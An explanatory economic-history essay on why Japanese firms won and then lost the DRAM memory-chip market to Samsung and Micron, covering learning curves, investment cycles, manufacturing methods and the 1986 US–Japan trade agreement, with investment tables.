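# Japan's lost lead in memory chips and what it says about how long technology leads last

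## What did Japan lead in during the 1980s, and how did it win that lead?

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the standardized chip that holds the data a computer is working on. American firms built the business in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s Japanese electronics companies made about three quarters of the world's DRAM. Samsung of South Korea took the lead in 1992, and by the early 2000s the large Japanese electronics groups had either left the DRAM business or pooled what remained of theirs in a joint company, Elpida Memory. Chris Miller's book *Chip War* (2022) is the best-known account. Economists still disagree about why this happened, and the case is relevant to how long firms and countries can expect to keep a lead in chips and artificial intelligence today.

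A firm has a research lead if it is first to design or demonstrate a technology, and a market lead if it has the largest share of sales. Japanese firms came to hold both leads in DRAM, but the famous statistics measure the market lead.

### The chip and its market

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor, with a transistor as the switch, according to a 1986 US International Trade Commission (USITC) report on imports from Japan. The cells sit in a grid, and access is "random" because the computer can reach any of them directly by row and column. The memory is "dynamic" because the charge leaks away and circuits must keep restoring it. Static memory needs no refreshing, but it costs more because makers cannot pack its cells as tightly. Computers needed a lot of working memory, and DRAM was the cheap way to supply it.

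Japanese and American DRAMs had the same pin layout, so a computer maker could use either. Irwin (1996) concludes in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that the market came close to perfect competition, with many sellers offering nearly identical products and buyers choosing on price. Bown and Wang (2024) still rank memory as the most commoditized kind of chip in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, though probably also the most complex product traded as a commodity.

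Large computer makers tested each supplier's chip before buying it, which took from a few weeks to six months. USITC found that a buyer with three or four approved suppliers often had no interest in adding another. A firm that was late with a new chip could miss the biggest orders even if its product was as good as its competitors'.

A new generation of DRAM arrived about every three years, usually with four times the capacity of the one before: 1K (1,024 bits) in 1970, 4K in 1973, 16K in 1976, 64K in 1979, 256K in 1982, 1Mb in 1985 and 4Mb in 1989. Buyers switch when the new chip's price per bit falls to that of the old one. Irwin notes that a firm unprepared for the switch could lose its sales within months.

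Within a generation of memory chips, cost depends mostly on yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. Early on, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty, but with experience the failure rate can drop below 10%. A wafer costs about the same to process either way, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

As production costs fall, memory chip prices and profit margins fall too. The 4Mb chip, for example, sold for around $40 when the leading firms began volume production and about $2 within four years (Lee, 2015, *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*). Most of the profit from each generation of chips therefore goes to the firms that reach volume production early, which is why Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong (2025), in *Chips in Japan*, treat time-to-market as the decisive variable.

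The DRAM market also goes through booms and busts. A plant is expensive to build, but each additional chip costs little to make, so when demand weakens, firms cut prices and keep their lines running. Because every maker does this, the price collapses. Firms that stop investing in the slump then lack capacity when demand returns.

### The learning curve

Economists describe the fall in cost with experience by a simple formula:

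c(Q) = c1 × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of chips made so far, c1 is the cost of the first one, and b sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the share of unit cost saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means b ≈ 0.32. At that rate, a firm with four times its rival's cumulative output is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the rival's. If a chip costs the leader $6.40 to make, it costs the rival $10, and at a market price of $8 the leader earns $1.60 per chip while the rival loses $2.

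This textbook case for a lasting lead assumes that firms don't learn from each other. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested that assumption using quarterly data on prices and on the shipments of 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips from 4K to 16Mb. They had no cost records, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which each firm chooses how much to produce.

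The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across chip generations. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one more. Whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad made no difference.

Even if each outside chip counts for only about a third of a firm's own, learning from rivals adds up because there are many of them. Suppose one firm has made 4 million chips, a second has made 1 million, and all other firms together have made 15 million. Count each outside chip as 0.3 of a firm's own. The leader's effective experience is 4 + 0.3 × 16 = 8.8 million chips, and the follower's is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7 million. With these numbers, which are invented but not unrealistic, the leader's unit cost is about 92% of the follower's, compared with 64% under the simple formula.

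Even less carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizable benefit in only two cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1Mb. Consistent with this, seven firms that had never made DRAMs entered at the 64K generation, while five left.

The estimates for individual chips depend on the statistical model. When the economists allowed for a steady time trend, the learning rate for the 1Mb chip dropped to about 1% and the rate for the 4Mb chip rose above 30%, although the average hardly moved. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a similar learning rate of around 22% and strong learning across borders, but they find, contrary to the earlier study, that a plant's experience with one technology helps it with others. Their data cover contract manufacturers, known as foundries, from 2004 to 2019,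 so both results may be right.

If the 1994 estimates are roughly correct for DRAM, experience could protect a leader for the three to five years of a product cycle and not much longer. Firms had to compete for the lead again in each new generation. Chang Gyu Hwang, a former head of Samsung's memory business whom Lee quotes, recalled a different number one each time: NEC at 256K, Toshiba at 1Mb, Hitachi at 4Mb. All three are Japanese, and past output alone does not explain why Japan stayed ahead as the leading firm changed.

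### From under 30% to 75%

Japanese memory makers lagged behind American designs in both the 4K and 16K generations, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. They gained ground because they had capacity when American firms ran short. After the slump of 1974–75, American firms were cautious about building plants, and they could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Even IBM, which made its own memory, had to buy DRAM from outside. Japanese firms filled the gap and had 40% of the 16K market by 1979.

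The same thing happened in the next recession, in 1981–82. American firms had just caught up in 16K chips when demand weakened. Japanese firms kept investing, moved to 64K chips, and held 70% of that market by the end of 1981. Irwin reports that the American share of the whole DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* puts Japan's peak share at 80% in 1987.

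Shares of all semiconductors are a separate matter, and people often mix the two up. DRAM made up only 7% of American chip purchases in 1985. Japan's share of the whole industry was much lower than its share of DRAM:

| Date | Japan's share of DRAM | Japan's share of all semiconductors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | under 30% | – | Irwin |
| 1980 | – | about 25% | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
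| mid-1985 | – | about 45%, level with the US | Irwin |
| 1986 | about 75% | 48% | Irwin; Negrine and colleagues |
| 1987 | 80% | – | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |
| around 1988 | – | over 50% | Negrine and colleagues |

Industry rankings by sales also tend to count only "merchant" firms, which sell chips to others, and leave out "captive" producers, which make chips for their own machines. The omission matters because IBM, a captive producer, was by far the largest chipmaker in the world in the mid-1980s, with an output reputedly almost 25% above that of NEC, the next largest.

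### Why Japanese firms won

Money is the explanation that best fits the timing. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese chipmakers put about 28% of their sales into plant and equipment, against 16% for American firms. Many belonged to business groups built around a large bank, which could own shares in them and sit on their boards, ties that American law forbade. Irwin considers these ties perhaps Japan's most decisive advantage, because they let firms keep building through a slump. He relies on a 1990 study by Hoshi, Kashyap and Scharfstein, which found that Japanese companies with bank ties invested and produced more during financial distress than those without them. The study compared only Japanese firms, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure how much of the DRAM gap bank ties explain.

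The Japanese producers also benefited from being large, diversified electronics groups that could absorb losses on memory, while most of their American rivals were midsized companies that depended on chip sales. High American interest rates and a strong dollar in the early 1980s added to Japan's advantage.

Japanese suppliers also won orders on quality. At an industry conference in 1981, a representative of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard presented data showing that Japanese 16K chips had far fewer defects than American ones. American producers heatedly denied this but later conceded it, and long-term contracts moved to Japan. It is less clear whether Japanese factories were also cheaper to run. A 1986 estimate put 16K yields in both countries at about 2% when production began in 1978, rising by 1982 to 39% in Japan and 26% in the United States. Irwin and Klenow, with richer data, found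 no sign that Japanese firms learned faster or had lower costs, though buyers could still prefer their chips for being more reliable.

Domestic demand gave Japan's chip industry its base. Consumer electronics accounted for 47% of Japanese chip demand in 1984, against 8% in the United States, and the ten largest chipmakers themselves used half of the country's chips. Foreign companies struggled to sell there. Japan restricted chip imports with quotas until 1975, and the American share of the market barely changed after it lifted them. These conditions explain Japan's strength in chips generally better than its strength in DRAM, which went mainly into computers and telecommunications equipment. Negrine and colleagues single out the expansion of NTT, the state telephone company, which is more relevant to DRAM.

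Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also sponsored the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project from 1976 to 1979, in which Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba jointly researched how to make denser chips. Negrine and colleagues use an estimate of about $150 million for the public contribution, while Irwin's estimate is $200 million. The project covered basic manufacturing technology and circuit design and left product development to the companies.

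Opinions of the project differ widely. Computer History Museum's *1978*, a page on research consortia, credits the programme and its commercial follow-up with Japan's jump to leadership in 64K memory chips. Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* also calls it highly successful, and cites its director, Yasuo Tarui, who attributed part of the success to choosing fundamental problems that the firms shared. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, recounts that Japanese policymakers believed in its success enough to launch a series of similar projects during the 1990s slump. By contrast, Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, says MITI's role was "wholly exaggerated" by sympathizers of the American industry. Negrine and colleagues take a middle position. They say the project produced real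 advances, including in electron-beam lithography (a way of drawing very fine patterns), but that the companies did not send their best people.

The sceptics have the stronger case on market share alone. Japanese firms won their 40% of the 16K market while the project was still running, and they won it because American chipmakers had run short of capacity. The subsidy was also modest. American chipmakers spent about $2.3 billion on plant and equipment in the same four years, more than ten times as much, although research and factory spending are not strictly comparable. Still, the project may well have sped up the development of the 64K and 256K chips. Irwin and Klenow tested whether Japanese firms learned more from one another than other firms did, but could not tell from their data.

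Public help went beyond the VLSI project. NTT passed designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips to its suppliers at little cost. In the 1950s, MITI had decided which firms could license foreign chip technology, and according to Goldberg and colleagues it forced better terms for the Japanese side in 40% of the cases submitted to it. On a fair reading, the state helped Japanese firms reach the technological frontier, and their own heavy investment then won them the market.

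### The slump of 1985

Chipmakers were expanding in 1984, and Japanese firms doubled their investment that year, from $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. American microcomputer shipments, which had grown fivefold since 1981, then fell by 8% in 1985. Memory-chip prices collapsed and the market shrank by 60%. One group of producers that the U.S. International Trade Commission surveyed in the United States more than doubled its capacity that year but increased output by less than a third, and the share of capacity in use fell from 95% to 55%.

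American firms blamed Japanese dumping, meaning sales below cost or below the home price, and their complaints led to the trade agreement of 1986. But Japanese firms were also losing money and laying off workers. A US government working group, cited by Irwin, attributed three quarters of the fall in American companies' revenue in 1985 to weaker demand and only a quarter to lost market share. The slump hit producers in both countries, and those with less money behind them gave up first.

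National Semiconductor halted DRAM production in April 1985, and Advanced Micro Devices did the same in May. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful DRAM in 1970, announced its withdrawal in October. That month United Technologies shut down its subsidiary Mostek, which was reportedly just entering volume production of the 256K chip. Motorola also pulled out. Fifteen American firms had made the 4K chip, but only two American merchant producers remained in DRAM: Texas Instruments, which also had a DRAM plant in Japan, and Micron, a small company in Boise, Idaho, that made almost nothing else.

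## How did Samsung and Micron overtake firms that still led in research?

In 1983 Samsung, a Korean group with little experience in making chips, licensed 64K memory technology from Micron, and it later became Micron's strongest competitor. Both companies went on to beat the Japanese firms mainly on manufacturing cost, although Japanese engineers were still presenting the world's most advanced memory chips well into the 1990s.

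### Samsung's entry and who paid for it

In February 1983, Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-Chul, decided to make memory chips. Korean plants at the time mostly assembled chips for foreign companies. Kim (1997) explains in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* that Samsung chose DRAM because the market was large, the design was fairly simple, and Japanese firms had just shown that latecomers could succeed. The Korean government doubted the plan. One senior official privately expected it to be Lee's first business failure, according to Shin (2015) in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*.

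For a while, the official seemed to be right. Samsung had a working 64K chip by December 1983 and completed its first plant in May 1984, according to *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* in Asia Business Daily. In the slump that followed, the price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986, Samsung had lost about 200 billion won (roughly $250 million) on chips.

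The rest of the Samsung group paid for this. Its telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses passed money to the chip business, which invested about three times its sales in 1984 and 1985. Hyundai, another Korean group, started with static memory, struggled with low yields and also survived on group funding. Kim dates Samsung's recovery to late 1987, when prices rose under the US–Japan trade agreement, and says that Samsung then earned back five years of investment within one year. Shin instead counts seven loss-making years in a row. Their dates conflict, but both say the group's money kept the chip business going.

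Buying technology was expensive too. Samsung paid 12.5% of its chip sales in royalties in 1989 and still paid 6.7% in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* (1992). It also hired experienced people, including Chin Dae-Je, who came from IBM's research laboratory and led the development of Samsung's 16Mb chip. He recalled that IBM gave him a two-month bonus when he left because it wanted a strong competitor to the Japanese.

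### Who invested in the slumps?

The usual explanation for Samsung's rise is countercyclical investment, which means building capacity in a downturn while rivals cut back. The Japanese half of this claim holds up well. Parsons (1999), in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, collected yearly spending on chip plants and equipment from a Japanese industry yearbook. The figures cover all semiconductors, not only DRAM:

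| Investment, ¥ billion | 1981 | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 | 1990 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 40 | 48 | 140 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Hitachi | 34 | 42 | 130 | 30 | 110 | 60 |
| Toshiba | 20 | 32 | 148 | 68 | 125 | 80 |
| Fujitsu | 33 | 43 | 131 | 22 | 138 | 63 |
| Total | 127 | 165 | 549 | 160 | 473 | 283 |

In the recession of 1981–82, all four Japanese firms raised their investment. After 1984 they cut it, as American firms had done in earlier slumps. Their combined spending fell by 71% in yen over two years. The fall in dollars was smaller, at nearly 60%, because the yen was rising. These figures contradict an older claim, repeated by Shin, that Japanese firms kept investing steadily through 1985–86. Spending fell by another 40% between 1990 and 1992, although Fujitsu did not start cutting until 1992.

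The evidence for Samsung in the mid-1980s is thinner. Kim reports that the company kept building capacity through the slump, and its high spending relative to sales fits that. But any company building its first chip factories would spend far more than it earned, so the spending is weak evidence that Samsung planned to invest during downturns.

In 1992 Samsung was on course to invest more than twice as much as its average Japanese rival. The Los Angeles Times reported that August that Samsung would invest an estimated $1.3 billion during the year, nearly as much as its entire chip sales of 1991. The four Japanese firms invested an average of ¥71 billion each, about $560 million. The figures are comparable because both cover all chips.

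Shin also gives estimates for DRAM alone, which he made with Sung-Won Jang. Samsung invested an estimated $396 million a year from 1988 to 1991, 2.8 times the average of the same four firms, and $1,134 million a year from 1993 to 2000, 4.7 times their average. Lee gives the second figure as $134 million, with the same ratio. That would mean the Japanese firms spent an average of less than $30 million a year, so Lee's figure is almost certainly missing a digit.

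Another reason to doubt the ratio for 1988–91 is that it implies the Japanese firms put only about a fifth of their chip investment into DRAM, whereas Parsons mentions a share of about 60%. If 60% is right, the average Japanese firm spent around $430 million a year on DRAM, slightly more than Samsung did. Samsung was then a much smaller chipmaker, so it was certainly investing more for its size, but it may not have outspent its rivals on DRAM before 1992.

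Samsung invested during a downturn again later in the decade. DRAM prices fell by about 90% between 1996 and 1998, and Samsung then spent 13 trillion won on DRAM facilities from 1998 to 2001, according to KED Global's *Samsung prepares for DRAM upturn with bold investment*. Its competitors were still cutting back in 1998. But Samsung had also raised its investment in 1994 and 1995, when the market was booming. From 1993 to 2003 it invested an average of 26% of its chip revenue, not much more than the 23% for the rest of the industry. Samsung seems to have invested heavily in both good and bad years, and its spending stood out most when Japanese firms stopped doing so.

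### Larger wafers

Around 1990, chipmakers had to decide when to move from wafers 150mm across (6 inches) to wafers of 200mm (8 inches). The area of a wafer grows with the square of its diameter:

(200 / 150)² ≈ 1.78

A 200mm wafer therefore holds about 1.8 times as many chips of the same size, and slightly more in practice because less of the area is lost at the edge. According to Samsung's own figures, which Shin reports, each wafer needed 1.4 times the investment of the older size. The investment per chip would then have been 1.4 / 1.8, or 78% of the earlier figure. But because Samsung bought early, during a recession, equipment makers gave it large discounts. It paid only 1.2 times as much per wafer, which lowered the investment per chip to 67% of the earlier figure.

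Poor yields on unfamiliar machines could easily have wiped out a saving of this size. Only IBM had gone as far with the larger wafers, and the Japanese DRAM makers switched to them later. Samsung's managers had seen Japanese firms gain from an earlier change of wafer size and decided to take the risk.

Shin also credits Samsung's choice of capacitor. As memory cells shrank, a flat capacitor could no longer hold enough charge. Engineers could dig it into the silicon as a trench or stack it above the surface, and Samsung chose stacking. Samsung officials told Shin that Toshiba and NEC chose trenches and lost time when they had to switch. However, *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) lists Toshiba as still making trench-type chips at the 64Mb generation, so at least part of that story looks wrong. The case that larger wafers helped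 Samsung is stronger.

Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, several years before Korea overtook Japan. In 1991 Japanese firms together had 57% of the DRAM market and Korean firms 19%. The Japanese share was spread over several companies, so Samsung could pass each of them while Japan stayed well ahead. Even in 1994, about 13% of the market for 4Mb chips was enough to make Samsung the largest producer. Japan still led Korea by around 15 percentage points in 1995. Korea passed Japan only around 1998 or 1999. Kim cites a 1995 forecast that Korea would be ahead in DRAM by 1998, and Shin dates the change to 1999 for all memory chips.

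### Ahead at the conferences

The economist Chuma and Hashimoto, a former research director of Hitachi's central laboratory, reviewed the DRAM papers at the industry's two main technical conferences to see who led in research. One conference covered circuit design and the other covered manufacturing processes. American firms dominated the design presentations until the 64K generation. Japanese firms then dominated from 256K to 1Gb, a chip that first appeared at the conference in 1995. Samsung presented little until the mid-1990s. Micron presented no DRAM papers at the design conference and only a few at the manufacturing conference.

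Samsung caught up with Japanese firms in bringing new chips to market, then overtook them. Hitachi presented a 64Mb chip in 1991, but Samsung and NEC both started selling one in 1994. Hitachi was among the firms that showed a 1Gb chip in 1995, but Samsung was the first to sell one, in 2004. The authors conclude that Japanese firms kept their technological advantage while losing the market.

Conference papers are a limited measure, though, because they show which firms could make a chip work in a laboratory but not which could make millions of them cheaply. Most of the design papers were about two pages long and served to show off a firm's best device.

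In the late 1980s NEC found a way to roughen the surface of a capacitor with tiny grains of silicon, so that the same cell could store several times as much charge. But Micron was the first to use the technique in a commercial 64Mb chip, in 1997. NEC and Samsung followed in 1998. Samsung may have learned it from NEC, since the two companies had agreed in 1994 to develop a 256Mb memory cell together.

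Chuma and Hashimoto then counted American patents related to this technique and found that Micron had 823, Samsung 119, NEC 47 and Hitachi 15. As an American company, Micron had more reason to file in the United States, but that hardly explains why Samsung had more than twice as many as NEC. Micron and Samsung also had far more inventors working on the technique. So Japan did lead in inventing and demonstrating, but its competitors put more people on turning this invention into a product.

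### Micron's smaller chips

Micron shrank existing chips faster than anyone else, rather than trying to be first with a new generation. Chuma and Hashimoto compared commercial 16Mb chips by area, setting NEC's 1991 chip at 100. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its own to 71. Micron sold two versions that year, at 41 and 28, and reached 20 a year later.

If we ignore the wafer's edges, the number of chips that fit on a wafer is inversely proportional to chip area. NEC's redesigned chip had 71% of the area of its 1991 chip, so 100 / 71 = 1.4 times as many fit on a wafer. Micron's smaller version of 1996 had 28% of the area of the original NEC chip, so 100 / 28 = 3.6 times as many fit. Micron could therefore make about 2.5 chips (71 / 28) for each one that NEC made on a wafer of the same size.

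Smaller chips also have better yields, because each is less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, with defects scattered at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose 70% of NEC's chips work. On an equally clean production line, a chip of Micron's size would have a yield of about 87%, and Micron's advantage in working chips would rise from 2.6 to about 3.2 times. The 70% is only an assumption, and Micron may have paid more to process each wafer, but it would have had to pay about three times as much to lose its advantage. People in the Japanese industry called this the "Micron shock".

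Much of Micron's method came from outside the company. IBM had invented a way of polishing a wafer flat between production steps, which allows finer patterns in the layers above. It granted the technology to Micron in 1988. Micron first used it for the wiring of its 64Mb chip in 1997, and a year later for the transistors as well. The chip's area fell from 123 to 59 square millimetres. Hitachi first polished both the wiring and transistor layers in 1999. Chuma and Hashimoto matched names on patents and identified 21 inventors of Micron's polishing technology who had apparently come from other companies, mostly IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. By 2005 Micron held over 50% more patents on the process than IBM.

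Samsung shrank its chips too, by using manufacturing techniques developed for the next generation on the current one. In the early 1990s it used the 0.35-micrometre circuit lines intended for its 64Mb chip on its 16Mb chip, which had used 0.42-micrometre lines. Shrinking the whole chip in that proportion cuts its area by about 30%. Samsung's 16Mb chip went from 127 square millimetres in 1991 to 93 in 1993 and 60 at the end of 1995. Chuma and Hashimoto's comparison doesn't seem to include this last version, so it probably overstates Micron's lead over Samsung.

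### Time in the factory

A memory chip loses value while it is being made. At the start of 1996, Samsung took about 90 days to produce a 64Mb chip. By late 1998, it had cut this to a little over 30 days, while Japanese firms still needed 60 or more.

If the price of a chip halves in a year, as the 128Mb chip's did, a firm that takes 60 days to make it instead of 30 sells it for about 5.5% less. In a business with thin margins, that can be most of the profit, and prices sometimes fell faster. The slower firm also has twice as much money tied up in unfinished wafers, and its engineers wait two months instead of one to see on finished chips whether a change has improved the yield.

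The figures for Samsung come from an article by Robert Leachman, a Berkeley engineer who had been Samsung's leading manufacturing consultant and so had an interest in the programme's success. But they are consistent with his earlier survey with David Hodges, which found that American factories in the early 1990s were generally ahead of the major Japanese ones in production speed, though Japanese factories still had better yields.

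Chuma and Hashimoto blame the Japanese factories' slowness on the way they scheduled work. Most of them released wafers into the line according to planned demand, whether or not the next machines were free, so unfinished wafers piled up. Toyota had made the opposite method famous, starting new work only when there is room for it. American chipmakers adopted software built on that idea in the 1990s, followed by Samsung and others, but most Japanese chipmakers kept their own older systems until late in the decade. Japanese accounting rules made this easier, because unfinished wafers counted as assets however long they sat.

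Samsung also moved new designs into production quickly. Shin describes teams of design and factory engineers who worked on a chip together from the start, on the same site. They ran pilot lines to estimate the yield before mass production, and they investigated several likely causes of a problem at once instead of one after another. Most of this account comes from interviews at Samsung, which had reason to present itself favorably, but the company's record with the 64Mb and 128Mb chips suggests that methods like these worked.

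### Cheap memory for personal computers

The personal computer made the price of DRAM matter even more. By Chuma and Hashimoto's figures, the price per bit fell to a fifth of its 1985 level by 1995, and to 1/250 of its 1995 level by 2005. That is a fall of about 15% a year in the first decade and 42% in the second, so a firm whose costs fell by 20% a year could have prospered before 1995 and gone broke afterwards.

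Japanese firms may have been slow to adapt because they had learned to build for makers of large computers and telephone equipment, who wanted memory that would work for many years, while PC makers wanted cheap memory that would last as long as the PC. This popular explanation is plausible, and it would explain how a strength in 1980 became a weakness by 1995, but the evidence is indirect. Chuma and Hashimoto mention a slow response to the PC as one of the conventional explanations, and their measurements show that Japanese firms were selling larger chips than Micron. They did not measure how long the chips lasted or whether designing for durability kept them large.

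There is better evidence that the Japanese firms got their timing wrong. Capacity usually quadrupled from one generation of chips to the next, but after 64Mb it only doubled, to 128Mb, partly because manufacturing had become so difficult and partly because makers of cheap servers and workstations wanted more memory right away. In 1994 Samsung had put people from different departments in charge of deciding what to make next, and it brought out a 128Mb chip in early 1998. Its Japanese rivals, whose research, production and sales departments still worked largely in sequence, followed in 1999. So many of them entered the market together that the price halved within a year. Hitachi skipped the 128Mb chip and packaged its small 64Mb chips together instead, but it couldn't keep up with the falling price either.

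### The exits

Until 1995, chip sales at NEC and Hitachi grew at about the same rate as the world DRAM market. High prices had kept less efficient producers profitable, and when prices collapsed in 1996, both companies' sales began to shrink.

Fujitsu left the commodity DRAM business in December 1998. NEC and Hitachi moved their DRAM businesses into a joint company, Elpida, in December 1999. Toshiba left in December 2001, and Mitsubishi Electric followed in October 2002. Elpida was then the only Japanese company still making commodity DRAM.

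## Did the trade agreement, scarce capital or a shift to other chips cause the decline?

Samsung and Micron took the DRAM market by making chips more cheaply, but that doesn't explain why much larger Japanese companies failed to respond. Some writers blame the 1986 trade agreement with the United States. Others blame a shortage of money after Japan's stock and property bubble burst around 1990, or the growing importance of chips other than memory. Looking at when prices, investment and market shares changed helps to distinguish between these explanations.

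### The 1986 agreement

The agreement grew out of several American complaints in 1985. Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping 64K DRAMs, the industry association argued that Japan's market was closed to foreign chips, and the Commerce Department opened its own case on 256K and later chips. Antidumping duties soon looked inevitable, although Irwin thinks almost nobody except Micron wanted them. Duties would have made American computer makers pay more for chips than their foreign competitors did. Japanese firms preferred to export fewer chips at higher prices, because they would keep the extra money instead of paying it as duty.

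The American and Japanese governments settled in July 1986. Japan agreed to end dumping in the United States and, in vaguer terms, in other countries. Every quarter the Commerce Department set a minimum price, or "fair market value", for each Japanese exporter. In a secret side letter, the Japanese government also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have "slightly above 20 percent" of Japan's chip market in five years, up from about 10%.

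Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no legal power to enforce this. It told companies to produce less so that export prices would rise, and it could hold up the export licences of those that refused. Compliance was weak at first. On 27 March 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, which Irwin describes as the first such action against Japan since the war. Some reports suggested that MITI officials were secretly pleased, because companies now had a reason to follow their directives.

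The price controls were short-lived. Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries ended in 1988, after an international trade panel upheld a European complaint. The American price floors ended in 1991, when the two governments renegotiated the agreement under pressure from American computer makers. The 20% target stayed in place, and foreign firms reached 20.2% at the end of 1992.

There is good evidence that the trade agreement helped Japan's competitors. Negrine and colleagues argue that its price floors made Japanese DRAMs less competitive and let Korean companies undercut them. The agreement did not cover Korean firms, and Irwin concludes that higher prices sped up their entry. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. According to Chuma and Hashimoto, sales at Samsung's chip business and Micron grew by about 40% a year from 1986 to 1995, while those at NEC and Hitachi grew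 by about 10%. Over nine years, 40% annual growth multiplies sales by about 21, and 10% growth by about 2.4.

But the Japanese firms also made money from the higher prices. They reportedly earned $1.2 billion on 1Mb chips in 1988, which they could spend on research and new products. Without the agreement, they would probably have faced antidumping duties, which would also have helped Korean firms in the American market but brought the Japanese firms no extra profit. So the agreement strengthened Japan's rivals, but it didn't leave Japanese chipmakers short of money.

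The agreement may have done more harm through the factories that Japanese firms built abroad. Chuma and Hashimoto report that most major firms, though not Toshiba, invested in their own overseas plants, partly under strong guidance from the Japanese government. The firms later closed or left all of these plants. The overseas plants may have left the firms less money for advanced plants at home, but Chuma and Hashimoto give no figure for the cost.

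The history of DRAM prices also limits how much the agreement can explain. The price per bit rose soon after the agreement took effect, stayed almost flat from 1991 to 1995 and then collapsed. Chuma and Hashimoto credit the agreement with keeping prices high throughout the decade to 1995. But the American price floors had ended by 1991, so they can't have kept prices up for the next four years. Strong demand for personal computers is a more likely reason prices stayed high.

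Those flat years may help to explain how steep the later fall was. Chuma and Hashimoto fitted a curve to prices since 1977:

price per bit ∝ (total bits produced so far)^(−0.68)

The price fell by 1 − 2^(−0.68), or about 38%, with each doubling of total output. Between 1991 and 1995, output kept growing but the price hardly moved, so it rose relative to this trend. High-cost manufacturers could survive for a few more years, but they faced a larger decline when the market turned down.

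### Did MITI hold back investment?

The economist Kenneth Flamm argued in 1996 that MITI had also pressed some Japanese firms to limit new capacity, even after demand recovered. That would help to explain why DRAM was so scarce and expensive in 1988, and it would mean that the agreement had weakened Japanese firms directly. Parsons compared this claim with each firm's investment and production. The ratios below come from his figures, which cover all chips:

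| Chip investment as % of chip production | 1984 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba | 34 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| NEC | 24 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Hitachi | 24 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Fujitsu | 50 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 33 |

Parsons concludes that Flamm's claim fits Toshiba, then the largest DRAM maker, but not NEC or the industry as a whole. Toshiba's ratio stayed flat through 1989, while NEC's nearly doubled in 1988.

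Even the Toshiba case is weaker than it looks. Toshiba had cut its investment less than the others during the slump, so it had less to make up afterwards. By 1988 Toshiba's investment was not unusual, as all four firms were investing between 14% and 18% of production.

Memory made up only about 30% of Japanese chip production, so restraint in DRAM might not show in these totals. The four firms' combined investment rose from ¥190 billion in 1987 to ¥315 billion in 1988, so any general restraint was probably over within two years. The low spending in 1987 may also simply have been a lingering effect of the slump.

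In theory, the agreement could have pushed investment either way. A price floor should encourage investment by making a new plant less risky, but a promise to give foreign firms a larger share of the home market could discourage it. Parsons also cites Sumita and Shin, who think the agreement led Japanese firms to invest too much in DRAM between 1988 and 1992, the opposite of Flamm's view. The company figures show no general restraint in investment after 1987.

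### Was money short?

Scarce capital may have contributed to the decline. According to VLSI Research's *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry* (2012), a set of slides by an industry research firm, Japanese firms had paid for their expansion with bonds issued in the early 1980s. These came due in the early 1990s, when the firms' profits were weak and their banks were in trouble, but the firms were reluctant to borrow outside their own business groups. Negrine and colleagues also think a credit crunch made it harder to pay for new plants and research, though elsewhere in their paper they say financing from business groups carried Japanese firms through the 1990s.

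The yen's rise also hurt Japanese chipmakers. The yen averaged 245 to the dollar from 1975 to 1985 and 119 from 1990 to 1995, so a chip that sold for $10 brought in ¥2,450 in the earlier period but only ¥1,190 in the later one. They paid wages and many other costs in yen.

Chuma and Hashimoto think the end of the bubble had little effect before 1995, because chip sales at NEC and Hitachi kept growing with the market. Sales are a poor test, though, since high prices could have hidden a lack of new plants for several years. Investment is a better one. These totals for NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu again come from Parsons's figures:

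| ¥ billion | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip investment | 473 | 410 | 283 | 383 | 537 | 744 | 702 |
| After-tax profit of the whole companies | 353 | 357 | 198 | 92 | 111 | 159 | 234 |

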